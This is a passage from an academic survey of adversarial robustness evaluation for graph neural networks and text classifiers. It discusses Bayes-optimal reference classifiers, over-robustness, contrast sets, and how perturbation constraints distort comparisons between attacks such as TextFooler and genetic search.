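Attacks favor links to the other class over random ones, because those links are the most likely to fool a graph network. Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack against a network that ignores edges, so the attack used its whole budget without ever succeeding. At K = 1, the most likely class changed for 9.1% of nodes with one edge flip, 43.6% with three, and 90.1% with the node's degree plus two. These rates are close to the maximum, even though Nettack isn't designed to change the Bayes decision. They don't give the share of published attack successes that are spurious, because an attack that stops as soon as it fools its target will often use fewer flips.

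### Whether the label has really changed

Gosch and colleagues sometimes write that the most likely class has changed in these graphs, and sometimes that the ground-truth label has. These are different claims. If someone adds false citations to a biology paper, the evidence about its field changes, but it is still a biology paper.

The block model supports this objection. It assigns a node's class in the first step and generates the edges in the third, so editing the edges afterwards can't change the class. For example, if the typical node at K = 1.5 is a biology paper with three biology neighbours, its log-odds before the attack are 5.45, which corresponds to a 99.6% probability of biology. After an attacker adds four false links to physics papers, the log-odds fall to −0.32 and the probability to 42%, so the Bayes classifier wrongly predicts physics.

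This problem hardly arises with photographs when human vision is the reference, because a change in its answer also changes the label. In a citation network, the reference only makes the best guess about a node's class, which doesn't depend on that guess. Although the definition is the same in both cases, a change in the reference's answer here doesn't necessarily mean that the node's class has changed.

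A classifier can use only the evidence in the graph. If an unattacked paper has the same features and the same seven neighbours as the attacked one, no classifier can distinguish them, so it must give both the same label. Of the unattacked papers with this evidence, 58% are physics papers, so a classifier that predicts biology to get the attacked paper right will misclassify more of the unattacked ones. Misclassifying the attacked paper is still a mistake, and it may well harm someone, but a better classifier could not have avoided it without losing accuracy elsewhere.

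This reply is convincing only if attacks are rare. Suppose a share α of the papers with this evidence are attacked biology papers. The probability of biology is then α + (1 − α) × 0.42, which exceeds one half once α is above about 14%. A few attacks might be enough to reach that share, because in the block model, before any attack, only about one node in 300 has exactly three neighbours from biology and four from physics. If a defender knows that people are adding false links, the best answer may therefore still be biology.

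The Bayes classifier of Gosch and colleagues treats every edge as if the random process had produced it, so it doesn't account for attackers. Their percentages are therefore best read as the share of nodes whose most likely class, for someone who trusts every edge, would change after a given number of edits. For a monitoring system likely to face manipulation, the reference classifier would also need to model what attackers do, and its predictions would probably change less often.

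Research on community detection, the task of dividing a graph into its groups, already treats the problem this way. *Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) describes a line of work in which a block model generates a graph and the algorithm receives a corrupted copy. The groups are fixed before the corruption, so the edits make them harder to find but don't change them. An algorithm can't always recover the groups from the edges, and the paper's method has to look up some nodes' true labels to do better than chance.

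In other applications, an attack does change the label. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over an ordinary social media account and tries to go unnoticed. The account was harmless and is now malicious, and its new links are the work of its new owner. A classifier that keeps calling it harmless is making a serious mistake. Whether "the label changed" is the right description therefore depends on what the label records:

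| Case | What the label records | Effect of the new edges |
|---|---|---|
| False citations added to a paper | The paper's subject | The evidence is misleading, the label is the same |
| A hijacked account | What the account's current user is doing | The edges reflect a label that has changed |
| An edge added in a triangle count | A property of the graph itself | The edges can change the label directly |

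The hijacked account's edges are evidence that its label has changed, though they didn't cause the change. For false citations, an evaluator can keep the original label as the truth and report both how often attacks succeed and how many of the successful ones also change the reference's answer. The first figure measures how often users would receive a wrong answer, and the second counts the errors that a better reading of the same graph could not have prevented.

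### From the block model to Cora

Nobody knows the random process that produced Cora, so nobody can calculate its Bayes classifier. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that a reference classifier is hard to derive for real data, but argue that similar conclusions may hold for some real graphs because most nodes in those graphs also have few neighbours.

That inference is reasonable, but it depends on whether the edges or the features reveal more about the class. The block model matches Cora's number of edges but not how informative its features are. If the words in an abstract identify the field about as well as the features do at K = 5, even a budget of a node's degree plus two would change the most likely class of only 9.1% of nodes, compared with 99.4% at K = 1. An evaluator could narrow this range by measuring how accurately the abstracts predict the field without the citations.

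The number of classes also matters, and Cora has seven while the model has two. If Cora's classes were all the same size, each would have about 387 papers. The average of 3.16 neighbours from a paper's own class would then imply p ≈ 0.82%, and the 0.74 from the other six classes would imply q ≈ 0.032%. Each edge would contribute log(0.82/0.032) ≈ 3.2 to a comparison between two classes, more than twice as much as in the two-class model, so the features would have less influence for a given K. To make a particular field the most likely, though, the attacker would have to add links to papers from that field, because links spread over several other fields would support different classes.

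The model may also overstate the combined evidence from several edges. It draws every edge independently, so four links to physics papers count as four separate pieces of evidence. In a real network, a paper that cites one article on a topic often cites others from the same group, so the fourth citation is weaker evidence than the first. Unedited papers with unusual citations would then be more common than the model predicts, and changing the most likely class would take more edits.

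The block model's degree distribution is a smaller concern. It doesn't follow the power law seen in many real networks, but most nodes have between two and five neighbours, as in Cora. Gosch and colleagues also studied a second random process whose degrees do follow a power law. They prove that there, too, the fastest way to change the Bayes decision is to link the node to the other class and cut its links to its own.

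An evaluator could train a classifier on Cora and use it as the reference, but its errors would then count as the truth. If the reference gives too much weight to one new edge, its prediction will change too soon and the evaluation will miss real failures of the network under test, while too little weight will delay the change and lead the evaluation to record failures where the network was right to change. Suggala and colleagues discuss a related problem in training. When the reference is not the best possible classifier, the goals of accuracy and robustness conflict, and giving robustness more weight moves the trained classifier closer to the reference's mistakes. The reference also has to be better than the network being tested, and someone who had such a classifier would probably use it instead.

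### How later work uses the test

*AHSG* avoids the lack of a reference for real data by testing attacks on block-model graphs. It introduces an attack that tries to preserve what nodes of the same class have in common, and compares it with earlier attacks at K = 0.5, where the features alone reveal little. The Bayes classifier was right on 92.4% of nodes in the clean graph, and a standard graph network on 72.4%. The table shows how far each figure fell, in percentage points:

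| Attack | Fall in the network's accuracy | Nodes that the Bayes classifier no longer got right |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| GradArgmax | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| PGD | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| EpoAtk | 12.7 | 15.0 |
| GraD | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| AHSG | 13.8 | 2.1 |

Four of the five older attacks reduced the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, which is optimal on the clean graph, more than they reduced the network's. Under EpoAtk, for example, the network's accuracy fell by 12.7 points and the Bayes classifier's by 15. A drop of this size in the network's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the network. The AHSG attack reduced the network's accuracy slightly more but changed very few of the Bayes classifier's predictions, so most of its successes are probably real errors by the network.

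This is a useful way to compare attacks, and it shows that an attack need not rely on changing the most likely class. But it covers only one setting of the block model. The main experiments with AHSG use Cora and two other citation networks, where the same check is impossible, and an attack that does not change the Bayes decision on a synthetic graph with two classes may change it on a real graph with seven.

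In their paper on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues use the block-model results to choose a budget. When they attacked Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25% of the edges, many of the misclassified nodes had more changed edges than neighbours. They therefore limit the changes at each node to half its degree, rounded down, or to a quarter of its degree on a large network of arXiv papers.

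In the block model, a node whose neighbours all share its class keeps the same most likely class under this limit, because its edges still favour that class after the attack. The edges of a node with two neighbours from each class favour neither class, and its two allowed flips lower its log-odds by 2.88. That is enough to change its most likely class unless its features strongly favour the original one. A node with one neighbour has a budget of zero, so the test can't detect any weakness there. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three neighbours, so their limit is at most one edge.

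## Robustness that persists after the correct label has changed

A tighter budget protects classifiers that rightly change their answers, but it does not expose a classifier that keeps an answer it should have changed. Gosch and colleagues call this fault over-robustness. If f is the network under test and g the reference classifier, a changed graph G′ within the budget is an over-robust example at node v when:

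f(G)ᵥ = g(G)ᵥ (the network agrees with the reference on the original graph)

g(G′)ᵥ ≠ g(G)ᵥ (the reference changes its answer)

f(G′)ᵥ = g(G)ᵥ (the network does not)

In an adversarial example, perturbing the graph changes the network's answer but not the reference's. In an over-robust example, only the reference's answer changes. Judged by the reference, the network is wrong about the perturbed graph G′ in both cases, but an ordinary robustness test counts the over-robust example as a success.

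### A classifier that always gives the same answer

Suppose a classifier labels every paper as biology, whatever its links and abstract. For the five-paper graph, it satisfies the robustness claim on all 56 graphs, and would at any budget. Gosch and colleagues prove that such a constant classifier has no adversarial examples on any graph, because if it is right about the original graph, it gives the same label after any change.

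The constant classifier is wrong on the three graphs where A's correct field is physics. Neither it nor a classifier that follows the majority rule has any adversarial examples, so counting those doesn't distinguish them. Counting over-robust examples does, because the constant classifier has three and the majority-rule classifier has none.

Robust accuracy gives some protection against overrating a constant classifier, which is right about only one class. With two equally common classes, its robust accuracy is 50%. But if 99% of the accounts in a fraud graph are honest, a classifier that labels every account honest has a robust accuracy of 99% at any perturbation budget and never detects a fraudster.

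### Digits that turn into other digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues described the same fault in image classifiers earlier, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They studied invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that people label them differently but the classifier's answer stays the same. For each handwritten digit in the MNIST dataset, their program finds the most similar image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and builds the change from the difference between the two.

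Forty people labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the program succeeded on 37 of 100 images. When one of the researchers edited 50 images by hand within the same limit, the label changed for 88% of them.

The table shows how often classifiers gave the new label that people gave, on images where the change had succeeded. ABS and Binary-ABS are published defences, and all four classifiers were right on 99% of unaltered images:

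| Classifier | Changes of up to 0.3 | Changes of up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 0% | 8% |
| Trained on attacked images (changes of up to 0.3) | 0% | 16% |

Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% for changes of up to 0.4, and even a network with a proof of robustness failed in this way. The percentages come from a few dozen images at most. The undefended network also did badly, so the defences seem to have worsened an existing weakness. Another experiment supports this. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, and those trained against larger changes agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits.

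Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because the test set contains no such images. MNIST's digits are centred and cleaned up, so crude features can work well. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, and small changes to the image hardly affect that number, although it isn't what makes a digit an 8.

### Why no budget fits

Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to how a test measures the size of a change. Replacing "gripping" with "tiresome" reverses the verdict of the earlier film review by changing one word, while the paraphrase "a gripping movie from beginning to end" changes three words and keeps the verdict. A classifier that keeps the review's original label under any change of up to three words misclassifies the first version. A budget small enough to exclude that version also excludes the paraphrase, so a classifier can be robust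 within the budget and still misclassify the paraphrase.

Measuring perturbations in a better unit than words would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance perfectly aligned with the labels is, in general, as hard as solving the classification task. They call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. Anyone who had such a distance could classify new inputs perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

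The two goals conflict only if a test or training method requires the same label for every input in the perturbation set. A classifier can label both altered reviews correctly, as readers do.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained the networks on digits that were slightly rotated and shifted as well as attacked. The networks then agreed with people more often on the relabelled digits, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

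### Measuring over-robustness in graphs

For graphs, Gosch and colleagues measure what share of a network's robustness lies beyond the change of label. For each node, they count how many edge changes the network's prediction survives and divide by the node's degree. The average over all nodes is R(f). R(f,g) is the same average, except that the count stops when the reference changes its answer. The over-robust share is:

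1 − R(f,g) / R(f)

Here is an example with two nodes and a budget equal to each node's degree:

| | Node with four neighbours | Node with two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that the network's prediction survives | 4 | 1 |
| Changes that the reference's answer survives | 2 | 2 |
| Contribution to R(f) | 4/4 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Contribution to R(f,g) | 2/4 = 0.5 | 1/2 = 0.5 |

R(f) is 0.75 and R(f,g) is 0.5, so the over-robust share is 1 − 0.5/0.75 ≈ 33%. The network is over-robust at the first node. At the second node, its prediction changes before the correct label does, as in an ordinary adversarial example. A single robustness score can hide the presence of both faults in the same network, because the extra changes it withstands at one node offset its weakness at the other.

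Gosch and colleagues applied the measure to graphs from the block model, where they can calculate the reference. To look for over-robustness, they used a deliberately weak attack that links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. The reference is given the neighbours' classes, so each added link counts fully against the target's original class. A graph network receives only the neighbours' features, which resemble the target's, so its prediction tends to stay the same.

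At K = 0.5, where the features alone identify the class only 59% of the time, 30.3% of a graph convolutional network's robustness was over-robustness. The share fell as the features became more informative, to 5.2% at K = 3, because fewer nodes changed their most likely class within the perturbation budget.

The measure counts every such unchanged prediction as over-robustness, even when the prediction is correct. For example, it counts a network that still correctly classifies a paper as biology after someone adds false citations to it.

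### Label propagation

Label propagation classifies nodes from the links and the known labels alone, without features. Every node has a score for each class. A node with a known label starts with 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, and a node without one starts with zeros. The scores then spread along the edges in repeated rounds:

new score = α × weighted sum of the neighbours' scores + (1 − α) × starting score

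A neighbour's weight is 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the degrees of the two nodes. After the last round, each node takes the class with the highest score. Gosch and colleagues combine the method with a graph network by replacing the zeros at unlabelled nodes with the network's class probabilities.

Suppose an attack has left a paper with one neighbour from biology and three from physics, and the network still gives biology a probability of 0.9. If all five papers have four neighbours, each weight is 1/4. With α = 0.7, the scores after one round are:

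biology: 0.7 × 1/4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.445

physics: 0.7 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.555

The answer changes to physics, as it should if the label depends on the links. The next table gives results at K = 0.5. Nettack is a much stronger attack than the weak one, and GR-BCD is stronger still because it adapts to the network it attacks:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Over-robust share, weak attack | Nettack | GR-BCD |
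|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network that ignores edges | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% | not tested |
| Graph convolutional network | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% | 7.6% |
| The same with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% | not tested |

The predictions of the network that ignores edges don't change when edges do, so its 35.6% is about the highest share that the weak attack can reveal. The graph convolutional network's share is close to that.

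Adding label propagation lowered the share to 20.9% and greatly improved accuracy, partly because it supplies the neighbours' known classes, which the plain network lacked. Some of the 30.3% therefore reflects missing information more than poor learning. When the features are very informative, label propagation can slightly lower accuracy, as it did at K = 5, where the network's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.7%.

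The drop from 30.3% to 11.4% has a different cause, since the network is the same. Nettack picks edges that change the network's prediction sooner, often before the reference's prediction changes, so less of the measured robustness lies beyond that point. The graphs on which the network is over-robust still exist, but Nettack stops before reaching them.

Under strong attacks, the ordinary robustness measure ranked the models in nearly the same order as the measure that stops counting when the correct label changes, but under weak attacks the two rankings could differ a great deal. For example, label propagation looked like the least robust method by the ordinary measure against DICE, a weak attack that adds random links to nodes of the other class. When Gosch and colleagues stopped counting at the change of label, it was the most robust method for K up to 0.5. The other models had scored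 higher on the ordinary measure by keeping predictions that were no longer correct.

### High robustness on Cora-ML

Real graphs have no known reference for when the correct label changes, so Gosch and colleagues could only look for suspiciously high robustness. On Cora-ML, they took papers that a graph convolutional network had classified correctly and added links to similar papers from one other field until the prediction changed. Most predictions stayed the same even when the added links outnumbered the paper's original links several times over. For papers with one original link, the median prediction withstood more than ten added links.

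They suspect that the most robust quarter of these predictions are over-robust. Consistent with this, adding label propagation cut the extreme values while accuracy barely changed (from 87.1% to 86.7%).

But this evidence is only suggestive, because nobody knows how many added links it takes to change the most likely field of these papers. In the block model, for a typical node whose only neighbour is in its own class, two links to the other class are enough to change the most likely class at K = 1.5, but at K = 5 it takes ten. If Cora-ML's abstracts are as informative as the block model's node features at K = 5, a prediction that survives nine misleading links may be reasonable. The added links also went to papers with similar content, and such links are the least likely to change the network's prediction. And when Gosch and colleagues plotted the results paper by paper for several datasets,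 they used the rival field that needed the most links, whereas an attacker would choose the one that needs the fewest.

### When accuracy and robustness don't conflict

The proof by Gosch and colleagues that accuracy and robustness need not conflict concerns a single new node added to a fully labelled graph. They consider a classifier chosen to minimise:

error rate + λ × (λ₁ × adversarial loss + λ₂ × over-robust loss)

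The adversarial loss is the probability that the new node has an adversarial example within the budget, and the over-robust loss is the corresponding probability for over-robust examples. The weights λ, λ₁ and λ₂ can be any non-negative numbers. By the theorem, every classifier that minimises the weighted sum is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no classifier has a lower error rate, so giving weight to robustness does not reduce accuracy.

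It rests on three assumptions. The reference must itself be Bayes-optimal, the classifiers to choose from must include a Bayes-optimal one, and exact ties between classes must have probability zero. Without ties, there is only one optimal answer for each graph, so the optimal classifier agrees with the reference and both robustness losses are zero. Any classifier that disagrees with it on a noticeable share of graphs has a higher error rate, and its robustness losses can't be lower than zero. (The argument also needs the two to agree on attacked graphs. They do in the block model, which can produce any pattern of edges.)

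The result follows almost directly from using the optimal classifier as the standard for robustness. It shows that the goals are compatible, but not that training will find a classifier that meets both. Gosch and colleagues leave open whether common graph networks can represent the optimal classifier.

They also prove that the two robustness losses are not enough to evaluate a classifier without its error rate. By definition, adversarial and over-robust examples exist only where the classifier is right about the original graph. A classifier that always gives the opposite of the optimal answer therefore has none, so both of its losses are zero even though its error rate is as high as possible.

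### Contrast sets for text

With text, people can make the label-changing edits. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts, mostly the datasets' creators, make small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct answer. In one example, a debate claim that school uniforms should be "worn" is edited to say "banned", so an argument against the original claim supports the edited one. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right, so a classifier that always predicts the same label scores zero whenever the labels differ.

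On film reviews, BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it labelled both versions correctly in 77.8% of the pairs. People did almost equally well on both versions (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edits hadn't simply made the reviews harder. BERT's error rates of 6.2% and 15.8% add up to 22.0%, almost the same as the 22.2% of pairs with at least one error. If the original accuracy also holds for the reviews that were edited, hardly any pair had two errors, and nearly every failure was a pair in which BERT gave both versions the same label.

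The experts didn't consult a model while editing, so the contrast sets aren't tailored to one model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes. Gardner and colleagues stress that contrast sets can only reveal faults, since a few edits can't cover everything near an example.

The older term overstability sounds like the same fault, but it comes from tests in which the correct answer does not change. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a misleading sentence to the end of a paragraph. For a question asking which city Tesla moved to in 1880, they added a sentence such as "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". This sentence is not about Tesla, so the correct answer was still Prague. With such additions, the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%.

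Jia and Liang call reading comprehension systems overly stable because the systems treat a sentence about Tadakatsu as if it were about Tesla. But the systems' answers changed when the correct answer had not, so these are ordinary adversarial examples. In a contrast set, the correct answer changes, and a system errs by still giving the old one.

### Training against synonyms and antonyms

The conflict that Tramèr and colleagues found in images also appears in text. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, trained BERT to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, then attacked it in two ways. A synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer, and an antonym attack, which replaces one word with its opposite, succeeds if the model doesn't. SAFER and A2T are existing methods of training against synonym swaps:

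| Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| A2T | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced training | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER made the model much more resistant to synonym swaps but more likely to keep its prediction after an antonym swap. This may be partly because Chen, Ji and Evans took their "synonyms" from ordinary word embeddings, which often place opposites close together. Training on these words may have taught the model to ignore some changes of meaning. A2T made synonym attacks less successful without this side effect, so resistance to synonym swaps doesn't have to make a model less sensitive to antonyms.

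Chen, Ji and Evans's method, balanced training, teaches the model to represent a sentence and its synonym version similarly and its antonym version differently. It lowered the success rates of both synonym and antonym attacks. The antonym figures are only approximate because nobody checked that each swap changed the correct label. They give an example where replacing "great" with "bad" leaves the label unchanged.

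Training on label-changing edits can also replace one fault with another. In *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) tested the language model RoBERTa on questions about short match reports. Inserting "almost" into "She scored a goal from 25 metres away" can change the answer ("She almost scored") or leave it unchanged ("from almost 25 metres away"). Of the questions RoBERTa answered correctly before an answer-changing insertion, it answered only 11% correctly afterwards.

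After training on 500 original and 500 edited examples, the model reached 94% accuracy. But its accuracy was only 0.03% when "almost" appeared where it didn't affect the answer. The model had apparently learned to skip any sentence containing a word like "almost". A test for over-robustness therefore needs edits that leave the label unchanged but use the same words as the edits that change it.

### Contrast sets written and checked by language models

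Gardner and colleagues doubted that programs could write label-changing edits, because in most cases the program would already need to be able to do the task. Language models have since made automatic editing practical. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) used Google's Gemini to rewrite 1,500 sentence pairs, each labelled as an implication, a contradiction or neither. Gemini rewrote each pair once for each of the other two labels, producing 3,000 edited examples, and people reviewed a tenth of them.

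Even edits that people make to change the label sometimes fail to do so. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) examined 529 edits that crowd workers had made to change a review's opinion of the food or service. In 89 (17%), most human labellers found the opinion unchanged. The sample was chosen to include many such cases, so this isn't the usual failure rate. If a contrast set contains these edits, a model that rightly keeps its answer looks over-robust.

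Two language models used as judges rejected 84% of the failed edits, and 94% of the edits they accepted were correct according to the human labels. But they also rejected half of the successful edits, partly for faults the human labels didn't cover, such as poor fluency. If the judges reject subtle edits more often than obvious ones, the remaining contrast set will be too easy and will understate over-robustness.

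## Stronger search or looser constraints

The choice of edits also affects comparisons between ordinary attacks. A new attack can have a higher success rate than an old one because it searches better, because its perturbation set is larger, or because its targets are easier. Only a better search makes it a stronger attack. For a fixed classifier, the success rate is the product of two shares:

success rate = share of targets with a misclassified version in B(x) × share of those for which the search finds one

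Suppose half of the targets have a misclassified version and the search finds it 60% of the time, so the success rate is 30%. A search that finds it 90% of the time raises the rate to 45%. The old search could also reach 45% if a looser similarity threshold or an easier set of targets raised the share of targets with a misclassified version to 75%. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can run both searches on the same classifier, targets and perturbation sets, with the same number of queries, and then change one of these at a time.

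The size of the perturbation set can also change how classifiers compare. *ZeroGAR* (2026) tests graph models that classify without training on the graph in question, and reports attack success at low, mid and high perturbation sizes. On Cora, attacks on OFA and GraphCLIP succeeded almost equally often at the low size (5.7% and 5.6%), but at the high size they succeeded 14.2% of the time against OFA and 24.3% against GraphCLIP.

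Counting successful attacks by the number of changes they needed can mislead. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, most successes took a single changed word. Among successes with one to three changes, the older BiLSTM network appeared the most vulnerable and RoBERTa the least, but with four or more changes the order reversed. The reversal doesn't make RoBERTa the weaker model, because attacks had already fooled the BiLSTM on many texts with fewer changes, so fewer of its texts were left to need four.

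### The same search with stricter checks

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search and its target, BERT, and changed only the checks. TextFooler-Adj, the stricter version, has thresholds of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, plus a grammar check. They chose the two thresholds with the help of human ratings. The last two columns show how far readers agreed that the meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 to 5:

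| Texts | Success, TextFooler | Success, TextFooler-Adj | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TextFooler-Adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

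To see which check mattered most, they removed one at a time from the strict attack and measured its success again:

| Checks in use | MR | IMDB | Yelp | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| No grammar check | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| No sentence similarity check | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
| No word similarity check | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

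The word check accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence threshold was still 0.98. This fits Chiang and Lee's finding that sentence encoders give antonyms almost the same scores as synonyms. The grammar check made little difference, probably because LanguageTool misses many errors and the other two checks had already removed most of the bad swaps.

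On the MR reviews, removing the checks one at a time raised attack success by 1.0, 18.1 and 42.3 points. These gains total 61 points, less than the 76-point gap between TextFooler and its strict version. The checks overlap, so when one is removed, the others still reject some of the swaps it would have rejected.

Some of the 76% of reviews lost in the fall from 86.6% to 10.6% may still have fair adversarial examples, because the strict thresholds also reject good synonyms and favour other forms of the same word. In one surviving example, the attack changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT's prediction went from negative to positive. That is plainly an error by BERT, and 10.6% is a sizeable failure rate if most of the surviving swaps are this harmless.

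### Genetic search against greedy search

Jin and colleagues had reported higher success for TextFooler than an earlier paper had for GeneticAttack. The two attacks differed in their search, but also in their constraints. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler required a word similarity of only 0.5, while GeneticAttack used a threshold of 0.75. They therefore ran both searches on 1,000 MR reviews with the same checks:

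| Checks | Search | Success | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic (GeneticAttack) | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Strict | Greedy (TextFooler) | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic (GeneticAttack) | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Genetic search did better than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, which reverses the published ranking. TextFooler's apparent advantage had come from its looser constraints. Changing the constraints moved the success rate by more than 80 percentage points, while changing the search method moved it by at most 4.

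The size of genetic search's lead is uncertain. TextFooler's success rate on MR reviews is 91.1% in this comparison but 86.6% in the comparison of thresholds, and that 4.5-point difference is larger than the 3.9 points between the two searches. Under the strict checks, genetic search leads by about 14 reviews per 1,000, and part of that lead could be chance.

Genetic search also needed 42 times as many queries as greedy search under the loose checks and 164 times as many under the strict ones. An attacker limited to 100 queries per text would do better with greedy search. Comparing search methods is therefore of little use without a query limit, even when the constraints are the same.

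### The case that BERT is robust

Hauser and colleagues go further and conclude that BERT is much more robust than research on attacks suggests. They base this on human ratings of word swaps and on experiments with thresholds and training data.

They first made TextFooler's sentence check compare each new version with the original text instead of the previous version, then raised the thresholds. The columns marked "augmented" are for a BERT model trained on additional altered texts:

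| Word threshold | Sentence threshold | AG News | AG News, augmented | Yelp | Yelp, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 88.8% | 55.6% | 91.4% | 38.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, previous version | 85.0% | 52.4% | 90.5% | 29.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.878, original text | 25.0% | 16.1% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.85, original text | 22.5% | 10.8% | 42.6% | 10.3% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, original text | 11.6% | 7.1% | 25.2% | 7.8% |
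| 0.8 | 0.90, original text | 7.5% | 4.5% | 11.1% | 2.9% |

Comparing with the original text cut success on news items from 85.0% to 25.0%, with both thresholds unchanged. Two papers could report the same thresholds but success rates 60 points apart because of this one detail of the code.

To augment the training data, Hauser and colleagues selected up to 40% of the words in each text, prioritizing those that most affected the model. They replaced each with a random word whose similarity to the original was above 0.5, and kept the old label. This needed no attack during training, yet it prevented about two thirds of TextFooler's successful attacks on Yelp and over a third on AG News. Accuracy on unaltered texts hardly changed.

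They infer that the attacks succeed mainly by giving BERT unfamiliar text. TextFooler's replacement words support this. On AG News, the median word it replaced occurred 736 times in the training data, while the median replacement occurred only 18 times. On Yelp, the figures were 4,240 and 19.

Unfamiliar words only partly excuse BERT's errors, though. If a rare word is a true synonym, a reader who knows it still gets the label right, so BERT's error is real. The augmented training may also have created a new fault by teaching the model to keep its answer after many changes of meaning, since most words with a similarity above 0.5 are not synonyms. Accuracy on unaltered texts wouldn't reveal this fault, but SAFER, which also trains on swapped words, showed it in antonym tests by Chen, Ji and Evans.

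Training on the attacks' output gave mixed results. After TextFooler's examples were added to the training data, its success rate fell to 56.2% on AG News but rose to 95.1% on Yelp. Morris and colleagues found no significant change in robustness on MR reviews, whether they added TextFooler's 7,382 examples or the strict attack's 825.

The estimate that only about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid doesn't show how robust BERT is either. TextFooler stops at the first version that fools the classifier, so if that version is invalid, it never looks for a valid one. The share of texts with at least one valid adversarial version could therefore be much higher.

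Hauser and colleagues themselves object that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 miss many swaps that their raters accepted. Their experiments also cover only word swaps. Typing errors did far more damage than synonym swaps in the full checks by Huang and colleagues, and Morris and colleagues leave open how robust BERT would be to paraphrases that keep the meaning.

A later experiment suggests that paraphrases seriously threaten this kind of model. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) had people and language models rewrite statements to mislead ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT trained to detect lies. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random truthful statement and a random lie in the right order (guessing gives 0.5). It fell to 0.77 when language models did the rewriting and to 0.59 when people did. People reached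 their largest effect after 4.45 attempts on average, far fewer than the 77 queries of a greedy word search. However, free rewrites can add or drop details, so the experiment does not test paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that the attack success rates of 80% to 95% published around 2020 greatly overstated BERT's errors on close synonyms, but not the broader claim that "BERT is robust".

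### Language models used as classifiers

BERT dates from 2018, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since attacked larger language models used as classifiers, but those results are also hard to compare because the attacks differ in search effort and perturbation sets.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) varied the search effort directly. It tested classifiers of many sizes, fine-tuned from the Pythia and Qwen2.5 model families, and found that larger models were not always more robust. Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computation for every model size and attack tested. A paper that reports a success rate for such a model therefore needs to state how much computation the attack used.

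*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can't query the target while building the attack. The method uses other models to prepare K altered versions of a text, and an attack counts as successful if any one of them fools the target. If each version had an independent 20% chance of fooling the target, the success rate would be 20% for K = 1 and 89% for K = 10. Versions of the same text probably tend to fail together, so the gain would be smaller, but success rates for different values of K are still not comparable.

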